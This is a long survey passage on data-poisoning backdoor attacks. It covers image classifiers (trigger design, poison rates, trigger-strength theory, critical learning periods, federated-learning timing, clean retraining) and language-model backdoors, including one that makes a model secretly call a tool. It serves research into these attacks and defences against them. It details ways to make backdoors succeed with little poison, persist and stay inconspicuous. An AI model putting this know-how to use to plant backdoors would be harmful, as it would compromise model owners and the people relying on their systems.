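Peinemann and colleagues extend the argument to neural networks, but under more conditions. The networks are fully connected, use ReLU units and have no bias terms (the constants that layers usually add to their outputs). They must also be very wide and stay close to their random starting weights. The attacker must know how sharply the finished network's output can change near the poisoned example.

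The missing bias terms matter because they make the network's output proportional to the size of its input. For any positive $\alpha$,

$$f(x + \alpha x_p) = \alpha\, f\!\left(x_p + \frac{x}{\alpha}\right)$$

When $\alpha$ is large, the clean image $x$ is a tiny perturbation of the poison, so the network outputs the label it learned for $x_p$. Most image classifiers have bias terms and other components that break this rule, so the proof doesn't cover them.

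In experiments, the attack worked with much shorter examples than the theorem requires. Peinemann and colleagues trained small networks to separate odd from even digits in MNIST and vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10. One poisoned example made the backdoor work every time, with at most a modest drop in clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 example was no longer than the longest clean image, but the trigger added at test time was about four times that length, which ordinary pixel values would probably not allow. The researchers deliberately did not study whether a defender could detect the attack, and an unusually long vector is an obvious thing to look for.

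### The language-model counterpart

In language models, the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor hardly depends on dataset size. Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Planting 250 documents was enough at every model size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but planting 100 was not.

This does not settle the question for images. An attacker can choose a trigger phrase that almost never occurs in ordinary text, so the phrase is more like the dark corner pixel than a yellow square on a road sign. The main comparison also used larger models for larger training sets. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which may have offset some of the dilution.

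The number 250 isn't a constant for language models either. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a language model secretly call a software tool. In 161 training runs on one model with 4 billion parameters, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, and success became common only from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, since runs with too few failed even when nearly half the data was poisoned. Clean examples kept the backdoor from activating without the trigger.

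The same kind of experiment would take little compute on images. One could put 100 patched digits into training sets of 5,000, 20,000 and 60,000 MNIST images, keep the network the same, and pass each patched digit through it the same number of times. Placing the patch in the dark corner in some runs and over the middle of the digit in others would show whether the number of patched digits needed grows when clean images use the same pixels as the trigger.

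## Patches, triggers and trigger strength

A patch becomes a trigger only if three conditions hold. The network must be able to recognise the patch each time it appears. Training images with the patch must carry one label more often than other training images do. The attacker must also add the patch to inputs at test time. A network may also learn a pattern that nobody planted, such as a photographer's watermark on most pictures of horses, but that is not an attack.

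The tie between a patch and a label $t$ can be expressed as a ratio:

$$\frac{P(t \mid \text{patch})}{P(t)}$$

With ten equally common classes, the ratio is 1 if the patch carries no information about the label and 10 if every patched image has the label $t$.

### Four ways to patch a dataset

The eye patch in Al-qudah and colleagues' study had a random size and position and could appear on anyone's picture, so the ratio is close to 1. This variation also makes the patch harder to recognise, but the patch could not become a trigger even if its size and position were fixed.

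Suppose an attacker stamps an identical white square in the same corner of 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images and keeps their labels. The network can easily recognise the square, but each class has 500 of the stamped images, give or take about 20. The training updates to the weights that respond to the square therefore largely cancel, so adding the square at test time changes little.

If the attacker instead stamps only planes, no labels change, but every stamped image shows a plane, so the ratio is 10. This is a clean-label backdoor. Its weakness is that the network can recognise most planes without the square. Once the network gives a stamped plane a probability of 0.95 for the right class, the push on the square's weights is only 0.05.

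If the attacker instead stamps images of the other classes and relabels them as planes, as in BadNets, the ratio is again 10. But a network that ignores the square gives a stamped dog almost no chance of being a plane, so the push is close to 1, about twenty times as large as for the stamped plane. It stays large until the network has learned to use the square. The new labels must also agree. If each stamped image got a random label, the square would favour no class, though the network might learn to be unsure whenever it appears.

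### How closely a trigger must repeat

Attackers usually keep the trigger's appearance and position the same in training and test images. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) showed that such attacks are vulnerable to differences between the training and test triggers, and explored how a defender could exploit this.

Small differences between the training and test triggers do less harm to the attack. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, question the common belief that a perfect match is best. In one comparison, a backdoor they trained at full trigger strength succeeded 99.65% of the time with a full-strength test trigger and 91.62% at 0.7 of that strength. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes alternative triggers that activate the same backdoor. According to *Lilith*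 (2026), however, researchers still don't understand well when a backdoor will respond to triggers that differ widely from those in training.

A trigger is better described as a rule for altering any image than as a fixed pattern, because some triggers never repeat pixel for pixel, even during training. The rule might overwrite a corner, warp the picture or add a different faint noise pattern to each image. It must stay the same each time and leave a trace that the network can detect.

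### What the main kinds of trigger give up

A visible patch is easy for the network to learn, but a person who opens a poisoned file can see it. An attacker can also print the patch and stick it on a real object, which isn't practical with most hidden triggers.

A blended trigger mixes a faint picture into the whole image, like the cartoon that Chen and colleagues blended into faces. A warping trigger bends the image slightly along a smooth field. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) describes the result of WaNet, a well-known example from 2021, as imperceptible to people. A warp moves edges but leaves flat areas unchanged, so the change it makes depends on the picture. Sample-specific triggers vary even more from image to image. In one version, a neural network hides a short string in each image as faint noise that differs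 each time. To use any of these hidden triggers, the attacker normally has to alter the digital file at test time. According to *IU*, invisible triggers are also often limited to a single target class.

Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, compared several kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10, with changed labels throughout. DSA is their density-aware sample-specific attack. The table gives attack success at three poisoning rates:

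| Trigger | 5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch (BadNets) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended picture | 100% | 97.4% | 92.0% |
| Hidden string, different noise in each image | 98.1% | 84.1% | 48.3% |
| Reduced colour detail (BppAttack) | 98.3% | 12.8% | 5.1% |
| Density-aware sample-specific | 100% | 100% | 97.8% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 90.2% and 92.1% in all these runs. At a 5% poisoning rate, the choice of trigger hardly matters, but at 0.5%, or 250 images, two of the hidden triggers fail at least half the time. How much hiding a trigger weakens the attack also depends on the data, since the hidden string succeeded every time on MNIST even at 0.5%. Wang, Li and Wong ran each earlier attack at its default settings, so the table can't separate the effect of the kind of trigger from the effect of its strength.

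They also tested an attack called WaveAttack, but their clean accuracy and attack success figures on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs are identical at the two lower rates, which looks like a copying error.

### Moving images to where clean data are rare

The density-aware attack changes each pixel value by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels, yet it needs little poison. Its design starts from a simple model of what a perfect learner would do. Let $\phi$ be the poisoned fraction of the training set, $f(x)$ the density of clean images at a point $x$, and $\tilde f(x)$ the density of triggered images there. The learner then gives the target class the probability

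$$P(t \mid x) = \frac{(1-\phi)\, f(x)\, P_{\text{clean}}(t \mid x) + \phi\, \tilde f(x)}{(1-\phi)\, f(x) + \phi\, \tilde f(x)}$$

If a clean classifier would give $t$ almost no probability at $x$, the target class gets more than half the probability only when $\tilde f(x)/f(x)$ exceeds $(1-\phi)/\phi$. This threshold is 19 at 5% poison and 199 at 0.5%, so an attacker with less poison has to move images to where clean images are rarer.

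Wang, Li and Wong train one network to generate the triggers and another to estimate the density ratio, in 150 alternating cycles. This takes far more work than drawing a square, and the attacker also needs clean images and a classifier trained on them. A plain patch succeeds just as often on CIFAR-10, but the generated trigger is less visible and its backdoor is harder to remove. After an owner fine-tuned the poisoned networks on a small clean dataset, the density-aware backdoor planted at a 0.5% poisoning rate still succeeded 60.2% of the time, while none of the six competing backdoors exceeded 5.2%. The abstract gives this advantage as 50 to 85 percentage points, but in the full results it ranges from about 30 to almost 100.

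### Checkerboard

Clean-label triggers usually need more poison, for the reason the stamped planes illustrate. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a pattern that overcomes much of this disadvantage. The pattern slightly brightens one pixel and darkens the next by the same amount, alternating like a chessboard across the whole image. The attacker adds it only to training images of the target class and leaves their labels unchanged.

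Yang and colleagues derived the pattern without any training images. They looked for a fixed change that stands out from the natural variation between pictures. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so a change that makes neighbours differ should stand out. If $g_i$ is the change to pixel $i$, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, their simplified problem is to maximise

$$a \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} (g_i - g_j)^2 + b \sum_i g_i^2$$

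for positive constants $a$ and $b$, where neighbours share a side. No term in the first sum can exceed 4, and none in the second can exceed 1. A checkerboard reaches both limits everywhere, and the only other pattern that does so is the same checkerboard with light and dark swapped.

With ResNet-18, the results were:

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of all images | Share of target class | Attack success |
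|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 95.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0.1% | 10% | 96.39% |
| CelebA-8 (faces) | 20 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 100% |
| IN-100 (100 ImageNet classes) | 520 | 0.4% | 40% | 83.76% |

The pattern changed each pixel value by at most 10 brightness levels, or 16 on IN-100. On CIFAR-10, one poisoned image was enough for a 74.41% success rate. A network with no backdoor put 5.2% of the triggered images in the target class, so the effect is clearly learned. None of the seven earlier clean-label attacks with the same limit on pixel changes exceeded 10.18% on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned images.

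On IN-100, the attacker has to alter 40% of the target class, which may be difficult if the images come from many sources.

The trigger is also less reliable on some networks and on blurred images. With the same 20 images, it succeeded only 35.77% of the time on ViT-Small, a transformer network trained from scratch. Because strong blurring averages neighbouring pixels, it reduced success to nearly zero on CIFAR-10 and to between 9.68% and 12.53% on IN-100. Yang and colleagues partly restored the attack by using two-by-two-pixel blocks and more poisoned images. With 100 poisoned images, it succeeded on 51 to 71% of strongly blurred CIFAR-10 images.

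### A theory of trigger strength

A stronger trigger in training does not always help the attacker. When Yang and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks with a trigger of 10 brightness levels, training with the same strength gave 95.72% success and training with only 4 levels gave 95.92%. On IN-100, stronger training triggers did help. With a test trigger of 24 levels, increasing the training strength from 12 to 16 levels raised success from 89.21% to 98.14%.

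*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) explains how training with a stronger trigger can weaken the attack. It assumes that the attacker can freely choose the trigger's strength during training but must use a fixed strength at test time, as with a sticker that must stay small.

Their model has two equally common classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. The images in each class form a Gaussian cloud, a bell curve in many dimensions. The clouds have centres $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the images vary in each direction. The attacker picks images from class −1 that make up a fraction $\phi$ of the whole training set, adds a trigger $s v$ to each, and relabels them +1. Here $v$ is a direction of length 1 and $s$ is the trigger strength. The owner trains a linear classifier with weights $w$ by minimising

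$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i\, w \cdot x_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\lambda$ controls the penalty on large weights.

The results depend mainly on two numbers. The class alignment $h_\mu = \mu \cdot w$ measures how well the weights separate the classes, and the trigger alignment $h_v = v \cdot w$ measures how strongly they respond to the trigger. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the classifier's score within a class, then

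$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{h_\mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{attack success} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_{\text{test}}\, h_v - h_\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. The attacker wants the trigger's contribution, $s_{\text{test}} h_v$, to outweigh the evidence for the true class.

### Why attack success peaks

A very weak training trigger gives the classifier barely any pattern to learn, while a very strong one lets it fit the poisoned images with only a small weight on the pattern. Suppose fitting them requires the trigger to add 2 to the score. At $s = 4$ a weight of 0.5 is enough, and at $s = 20$ a weight of 0.1 is enough. A test trigger of strength 4 then adds 2 to the score in the first case but only 0.4 in the second.

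For the squared loss, $L(u) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-u)^2$, Flynn and colleagues obtain an explicit formula. It applies to large problems in which the trigger direction is nearly perpendicular to the difference between the classes, as most directions are in a space with thousands of dimensions:

$$h_v(s) \approx \frac{A s}{B + D s^2}$$

The positive constants $A$, $B$ and $D$ don't depend on $s$. The alignment rises roughly in proportion to $s$ at first and eventually falls in proportion to $1/s$. The peak is at $s^* = \sqrt{B/D}$, or in full

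$$s^* \approx \sqrt{\frac{1 + \tau g_\mu}{\tau\, \phi\, g_v\, \big(1 + \tau(1-\phi) g_\mu\big)}}$$

with

$$g_\mu = \mu^\top(\lambda I + \tau\Sigma)^{-1}\mu, \qquad g_v = v^\top(\lambda I + \tau\Sigma)^{-1}v$$

The number $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1. It depends on the covariance, the weight penalty and the number of pixel values per training image, but not on the poison.

When $\phi$ is small, $1-\phi$ is close to 1 and the two brackets nearly cancel. That leaves

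$$s^* \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tau\, g_v\, \phi}}$$

so the best training strength grows as one over the square root of the poisoned fraction. An attacker with a quarter of the poison should use about twice the strength. Going from 4% to 1%, for example, the full formula gives a factor between 1.97 and 2.

Increasing the trigger strength makes up for only a little of the missing poison. In the same approximation, the highest alignment the attacker can reach is proportional to $\sqrt{\phi}$, so with a quarter of the poison, doubling the strength gives 50% of the original alignment, compared with 40% if the strength is unchanged. Training at half or twice the best strength still gives 80% of the maximum alignment.

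The formula gives the strength $s$ at which trigger alignment peaks. Attack success will probably peak at a somewhat lower strength, because class alignment keeps rising with $s$ and works against the attacker. For other common losses, including the logistic loss, Flynn and colleagues prove that trigger alignment peaks at a finite strength, but they don't give a formula for that strength.

This result depends on the test trigger being fixed. If the attacker could use the same strength $s$ in training and at test time, the trigger would add $s\,h_v(s)$ to the score. For the squared loss this equals $As^2/(B+Ds^2)$, which never falls as $s$ grows. So an attacker who can edit the test image freely has much less reason to worry about making the training trigger too strong.

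### Why clean accuracy rises

At $s = 0$, the poisoned images are ordinary members of class −1 with the wrong label. They pull the weights away from the direction that separates the classes. A strong trigger gives the classifier another way to fit them, so the class alignment recovers.

This alone wouldn't improve a linear classifier's accuracy, because multiplying all its weights by the same number changes none of its answers. Accuracy improves because a finite training set also leaves random errors in the weights. The variance of the score is roughly

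$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma_\mu^2}{\|\mu\|^2}h_\mu^2 + \sigma_v^2 h_v^2 + \zeta$$

where $\sigma_\mu^2$ and $\sigma_v^2$ are the variances of clean images along $\mu$ and $v$, and $\zeta$ comes from the random errors. A larger $h_\mu$ stands out more clearly against $\zeta$. With unlimited data $\zeta$ would vanish, and at high trigger strengths accuracy would no longer depend on $s$.

Flynn and colleagues estimated these terms for two CIFAR-10 classes, with 3,072 pixel values per image and about 9,600 training images. The random errors accounted for 19.67% of the variance and the trigger for less than 0.5%. They give the poisoned fraction for this calculation as 5% in one place and 10% in another.

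The gain in accuracy is probably small at low poisoning rates. With 5% poison, the squared-loss formulas imply that class alignment rises by 6% to 11% as $s$ increases from zero to very large values. If random errors make up about a fifth of the variance, even an 11% rise would raise an accuracy of 85% by only about half a percentage point.

### Why low-variance directions work best

At a fixed training strength, the trigger alignment increases with $g_v$, which is largest when $v$ is the direction in which clean images vary least. A weight on a direction in which clean images vary a lot makes their scores noisier, so training keeps it small. Training limits the weight much less in a direction where clean images hardly vary. The dark corner pixel in MNIST is the extreme case, since it doesn't vary at all.

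Wang, Kundu and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2023. They proved that the best direction for a trigger of a given size is the one in which the density of clean data falls fastest. If the clean data don't vary in some direction, an arbitrarily small trigger in that direction can work.

The matched trials by Yang and colleagues only partly support this. They used the covariance of CIFAR-10 to compute a pattern that should stand out from natural variation, with the three colour channels free to differ. It succeeded only 10.23% of the time. When they forced the channels to change together, success rose to 93.48%, though the restriction can't improve the pattern's score on the theoretical measure. Horizontal and vertical stripes score equally on that measure but succeeded 58.44% and 84.01% of the time. Low variance evidently helps, but a deep network also learns some low-variance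 patterns much more easily than others.

### The check on a deep network

Flynn and colleagues tested their predictions on ResNet-18 with two CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes and automobiles. They pooled the original training and test images and used 80% of them for training. They poisoned the data at a rate of 5% by adding the trigger to airplane images and relabelling them as automobiles. That is about 480 images if the rate refers to the whole training set, as it does in the theory.

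The trigger brightened a two-by-two square of pixels in the top left corner. The experiments used 20 training strengths from 0 to 1.5 and a fixed test strength of 0.5. Strength is the Euclidean length of the change across all twelve pixel values (four pixels with three color channels each), so the test trigger raised each value by about 14% of its full range. The results are averages over 25 runs of 50 epochs each.

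All three predictions held. Clean accuracy rose with the training strength, and attack success peaked at a finite strength and then declined. In a separate test with equal training and test strength, triggers worked best along directions in which clean images vary little. This is good evidence for the general pattern, but Flynn and colleagues did not test the square-root rule on ResNet-18, because they used only one poisoning rate with that network.

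Their measure of strength also does not match how noticeable a trigger is to a person. A checkerboard that changes every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by 10 brightness levels has a length of about 2.2, more than four times that of the test square, though each pixel changes by only about 4% of its range. A trigger spread over the whole image can therefore be strong by the theory's measure and still be faint.

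### Outside the theory

The proofs cover linear classifiers with two classes, and the ResNet-18 test also had only two. With ten or more classes, the trigger has to raise the target class's score above that of the highest-scoring other class, which varies from image to image. Flynn and colleagues leave multi-class problems, deep networks and less uniform ways of poisoning to future work. Clean-label attacks such as Checkerboard also fall outside the model, because it assumes the attacker changes the labels.

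The model also assumes that the dataset stays the same until the weights converge. An attacker who added triggers to 5% of the images after every epoch would raise the poisoned share from 5% in the second epoch to 37% in the tenth. If the network converged fully in each epoch, the best trigger strength under the squared-loss formula would be 2.2 to 2.7 times as high in the second epoch as in the tenth. But a network carries over what it learned from earlier versions of the data, so the best schedule of strengths could be quite different.

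## Poison early in training and poison late

Clean images that arrive after the poison can overwrite its effect, which favours attacking late. But the first epochs shape the features that later training builds on, so an early attack does more lasting harm if clean data can't repair those features afterwards.

### How quickly an old error fades

A model with a single weight is enough to show the overwriting. Suppose clean training pulls the weight towards a best value, and poison has pushed it a distance $d_0$ away. If the loss has curvature $h$ around the best value, each clean step multiplies the remaining distance by $1 - \eta_t h$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$. After $T$ clean steps,

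$$d_T = d_0 \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - \eta_t h) \approx d_0 \exp\left(-h \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t\right)$$

When $\eta_t h$ is 0.01, 37% of the error is left after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. At a constant learning rate, the most recent poison therefore has the most effect. A falling rate counteracts this, because late poison then moves the weight less. This fits Wang and Chaudhuri's result that the best examples to alter tended to be near the start of the stream when the learning rate fell quickly.

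How much error clean training removes also depends on the curvature $h$. A weight that clean images never use, such as one attached to a pixel that is always dark in them, has $h = 0$, so clean training leaves its error in place.

In this model, clean training always moves the weight back towards the same best value. A deep network can fit its training images with many different sets of weights, some of which classify new images worse than others. Early data could steer training towards one of the worse sets, an effect that the one-weight model can't capture.

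### Blurred photographs at the start of training

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for lasting damage of this kind. They took the idea from biology. A kitten that loses the use of one eye for a while during an early stage of life, called a critical period, may never regain normal sight in that eye.

To imitate a cataract, Achille and colleagues shrank every CIFAR-10 training image to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it back to 32 by 32, which destroys the fine detail. After a chosen number of epochs, they switched to the original images and trained for another 160 epochs. When the blur lasted longer than the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was much higher than that of a network trained only on clean images, and up to three times as high.

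They then kept the blur at 40 epochs and varied when it began. It did the most harm when it started around epoch 30, in the middle of the phase in which accuracy normally rises fast. Blur that started after accuracy had levelled off did little or no harm. Because the dose was equal, this is better evidence about timing than the iris experiment. But the learning rate fell by 3% per epoch, so later blur also moved the weights less.

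The kind of corruption mattered as well as its timing:

- Turning the images upside down left almost no lasting harm. An upside-down photograph still contains the same edges and textures.
- Permuting the labels also left almost none. Here every class takes another class's name, consistently, so the network can learn good features and only its last layer has to change afterwards.
- Replacing every image with random noise did lasting harm, but less than blur. Achille and colleagues suggest that noise gives the network no information about photographs, while blur gives it some and leads it to learn, wrongly, that photographs contain no fine detail.

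The network's first layer supports this explanation. After clean training, many of its filters responded to fine detail. After a long period of training on blurred images, all the filters were smooth, and they stayed smooth when sharp images returned too late.

Achille and colleagues relate the timing to Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the network's output depends on its weights. Added up over all the weights, it is

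$$\operatorname{tr} F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(x)} \left\| \nabla_w \log P_y(x; w) \right\|^2$$

where $y$ is a label sampled from the network's own probabilities for the image $x$. In clean training this quantity rose steeply and then declined, even though accuracy went on improving slowly. Sensitivity to blur followed much the same curve. Blur also shifted information from the middle layers to the upper ones. If it ended early, the layers partly rearranged themselves, but after the decline they no longer did. Achille and colleagues call this a loss of plasticity. The two curves match well, though a match doesn't show that one causes the other.

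The effect also appeared in ResNet-18, in a fully connected network on MNIST and with the Adam optimiser, and it was stronger in deeper networks. Earlier studies showed that the sensitive epochs come early but, according to *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025), gave no systematic way to identify them during training, so an attacker who knows nothing about the network would have to guess when they occur.

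### Resetting the learning rate

The damage from early blur is largely reversible. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the ResNet-18 experiment and found the same drop, with accuracies about one percentage point lower than in the original. Resetting the learning rate to its starting value when the blur ended almost closed the gap to a network trained on clean images from the start.

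The one-weight model suggests why. What matters for recovery is the sum of the learning rates after the corruption ends, and the usual schedule in these experiments multiplies the rate by 0.97 after every epoch. If the schedule keeps running during the blur, the clean epochs that follow take much smaller steps:

| Blurred epochs | Learning rate when clean training begins | Total of the next 160 epochs, in epochs at the starting rate |
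|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 33.1 |
| 40 | 30% | 9.8 |
| 60 | 16% | 5.3 |
| 100 | 4.8% | 1.6 |

Achille and colleagues gave every network 160 clean epochs so that all would train on the same number of clean images. But by the measure in the last column, a network with 100 blurred epochs got less than a twentieth as much clean training as the control.

They anticipated part of this objection. They also found a critical period at a fixed learning rate and concluded that a falling rate can't explain it. But their fixed rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the starting rate in their main runs. The experiment rules out a falling rate as the only cause, but it doesn't rule out a small rate. Pawlak's results point to the small rate. Final accuracy was higher when the learning rate was restarted at a higher value, and restarting it at 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs of blurred images gave worse results than continuing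 the schedule.

Pawlak also tried other corruptions at a moderate setting, level five on a standard scale. Changes in brightness or colour saturation left no measurable gap. Fog, snow and Gaussian blur left a gap of less than two percentage points, while pixelation, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise left larger ones. Stronger corruption generally did more harm. However, after 140 corrupted epochs, Gaussian noise was the most harmful corruption at level five but the least harmful of the three that Pawlak tested at level nine. This agrees with the earlier result for pure noise, since the network can't learn much that is wrong about photographs from an image with hardly anything left in it.

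Training first on a small sample of clean images can be worse than any of these. When Pawlak began with only 2% of the training set and then switched to all of it, the loss of accuracy was larger than with the corrupted images. Resetting the learning rate removed this loss completely, but a little of the damage from blur remained after a reset.

### Damage to particular classes

In other runs, Pawlak corrupted images from only one, two or five of the ten classes during the early phase. The finished networks often misclassified images from the untouched classes as belonging to the corrupted ones. When five classes had been corrupted, the network mistook images from each group for the other, but it made no additional mistakes within the untouched group.

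The corruption may have acted as a clue to the label. If only cats are blurred, every blurred picture is a cat, and the ratio used for triggers, $P(\text{cat} \mid \text{blur})/P(\text{cat})$, is 10. The network could learn to treat missing detail as evidence for "cat" and later apply that rule to any picture with little detail. Pawlak didn't test this explanation, but it would be easy to check by blurring test images of other classes and counting how many the network classifies as cats.

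Overall accuracy can stay high despite class-specific damage, so an owner who checks only the average may miss it. Pawlak also concludes that this damage responds less to changes in the learning rate, but reports no accuracy figures for that comparison. The claim is plausible but needs a proper test, because this is the one form of early damage that an attacker might aim at a chosen class.

### Order can matter at a constant learning rate

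Early training can have lasting effects for reasons other than a small learning rate. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, studied networks simple enough to describe with equations. Each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, and the network's output is the sum of the outputs of two parallel pathways, $a$ and $b$.

Consider one feature of the data with strength $S$. If all $D$ layers of a pathway have the same strength, $u_a$ or $u_b$, then up to a constant that sets the speed,

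$$\frac{du_a}{dt} = u_a^{D-1}\left(S - u_a^D - u_b^D\right)$$

and the same equation holds for $b$ with the letters exchanged. The bracket is the part of the feature that the network hasn't learned yet. Kleinman and colleagues stopped learning in pathway $b$ for a short time. When they did this at the start, pathway $a$ learned the feature alone. By the time $b$ could learn again, the bracket was close to zero and nothing pushed $b$ to grow. When they did it late, both pathways had already learned their share and little changed.

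Depth makes this worse because of the factor $u_a^{D-1}$. A pathway that is twice as strong as a competing one grows twice as fast when each has two layers, but 16 times as fast when each has five, so a small early lead decides the outcome. In a four-layer simulation, an interruption in the middle of training affected only the features that the network had not yet learned.

These experiments show that order can matter even when the learning rate stays constant. However, the network's output ends up the same whichever pathway learns the feature, so this model has no equivalent of lost accuracy. Kleinman and colleagues did find losses in a second model, which fills in the missing entries of a table. Training that model on one task first worsened its performance on the next when features from the first task fit the second task's data well enough to leave little error to correct.

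Training on clean images corrects false associations that cause errors on those images. A backdoor is a false association designed to cause no such errors, so it can survive a long period of clean training.

### Patches and replaced pictures

None of these studies tested patches or randomly replaced pictures, so applying them to the attack of Al-qudah and colleagues is inference. The main difficulty is that the blur, flips and noise affected every training image or, in Pawlak's class-specific runs, a whole group of classes at a time. The iris attacker alters only 5 to 20% of the images per round, so the network can learn fine detail from the intact images from the beginning. When Lu and colleagues altered 80% of CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise, the remaining 20% were enough for about 87% accuracy. A single early round therefore probably does little lasting damage.

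Whole-image replacement acts as random label noise, and two experiments by Achille and colleagues resemble it. In one, a permutation gave every image a wrong label but kept the labels consistent, and the network recovered. In the other, the network trained on pure noise, which breaks the connection between images and labels as random relabelling does, and it partly recovered. Replaced pictures are still sharp photographs of eyes, so the network can still learn useful edges and textures from them. It should therefore recover from early label noise if clean data follow for long enough at a sufficient learning rate. Memorising the wrong labels could slow the recovery, and a direct test with random labels on real photographs would be better evidence than either experiment.

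The lasting effect of early patches is untested. The nearest case in Pawlak's experiments may be spatter, which imitates drops of water or mud on a lens and, like a small patch, hides part of the picture while leaving the rest sharp. It left no measurable gap at the moderate setting. A patch that regularly covers the iris could be more harmful, because the network might learn to recognise people by their eyelids or lashes, and once that works, further training might change it little.

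The attack's schedule also limits what early sensitivity could contribute, because altered images stay altered and the network never gets a later clean phase in which it could recover or fail to recover. The growing share of altered images helps the attacker if later training mostly overwrites earlier learning, but if the first epochs matter most, the attacker would do better with the falling schedule in the dose-matched comparison. All ten epochs might lie within the sensitive period, since the CIFAR-10 networks stayed sensitive for 40 epochs or more, but epochs on such different datasets aren't comparable.

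### Poison that stops before the end

The clearest evidence for overwriting comes from federated learning, where a server combines updates from many devices. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin and colleagues (2020) simulated 50 participants, five of them malicious, over 200 rounds. The server picked five participants per round. The malicious participants relabelled images of one class as another, such as dogs as cats, and the researchers tracked the model's recall on the attacked class.

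When the attack ran only before round 75, recall fell during the attack but recovered soon after it stopped, and the final models performed about as well as unpoisoned ones. A few CIFAR-10 runs took another 50 to 100 rounds to converge. When the attack ran only from round 75 onwards, the final model could be clearly worse, with recall about 10% lower in one CIFAR-10 example.

The late attack lasted 125 rounds and the early one about 75, so the late attacker also delivered more poison. This weakens the comparison between the final models, but it doesn't affect the finding that recall fell visibly under the early attack and recovered afterwards.

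Damage from late poisoning also faded quickly. Tolpegin and colleagues compared runs in which at least one malicious participant took part in the last round with runs whose last round was entirely honest. Recall was on average 12 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower for Fashion-MNIST when the last round included an attacker.

The 2024 study *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* found that a late attack did more harm than an early one, even though it was shorter. But an attack needs several rounds to take hold, so one that begins just before training ends achieves little. The study also found that the harm persisted for 30 to 50 rounds after an attack in its CIFAR-10 runs. Its attackers were much more active, with a 60 to 90% chance that any given update came from one of them, which may explain why honest participants needed longer to repair the model.

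The study attributes the fading to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose an earlier task while it learns a later one. According to the study, late poison is powerful because the network fits the clean images well near the end of training, so their gradients approach zero, while the gradients from unfamiliar poisoned images are still large. The poison then dominates the combined update even if few participants supply it.

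Backdoors can follow the same pattern. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) describes a backdoor in a model that predicts the next word. The backdoor soon faded when the attacker planted it in the first rounds, but lasted a long time when the attacker planted it after about 90% of training. The paper's explanation is that early updates from honest participants capture broad patterns common to all of them, while late updates mostly reflect peculiarities of each participant's data and so are less likely to interfere with the backdoor.

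*Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) describes a more recent image attack that deliberately starts late. The malicious participants train honestly until the shared model has nearly converged, then use it to compute faint triggers for every class at once and add them to their own images. Waiting gives them a good model for building the triggers, so the design doesn't show how much the late start helps by itself. Even after a late start, clean training can weaken the backdoor in rounds when the attacker is absent. If ten of 100 participants are picked per round, an attacker who controls five will be absent from about 58% of rounds.

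### A few clean epochs after a backdoor

When the owner of a single network trains it further on clean images, backdoors often fade within a few epochs. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, using three large networks pretrained on ImageNet. They put all the poisoned images in one portion of each dataset, 76% of the whole, and kept a separate 19% clean for later retraining. The poisoned images replaced 10% of the target class. The triggers were a black square in a fixed or random place, a faint wave across the picture, and a pattern based on directions in which the images vary little.

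Some of the attack success rates were:

| Network and dataset | Trigger | Before clean retraining | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Wave | 90% | 6% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Black square | 74% | 4% |
| NasNet, CIFAR-10 | Black square | 74% | 9% |
| ResNet-50, flowers | Black square | 75% | 8% |
| NasNet, flowers | Black square | 65% | 18% |

Clean accuracy barely changed. Some of the remaining attack successes are ordinary misclassifications. ResNet-50 misclassified about 26% of clean CIFAR-10 images. If those errors were spread evenly across classes, about 3% of the other classes' images would be assigned to the target class even without a backdoor. The estimate for NasNet on flowers is also about 3%, so most of its remaining 18% success rate comes from the backdoor.

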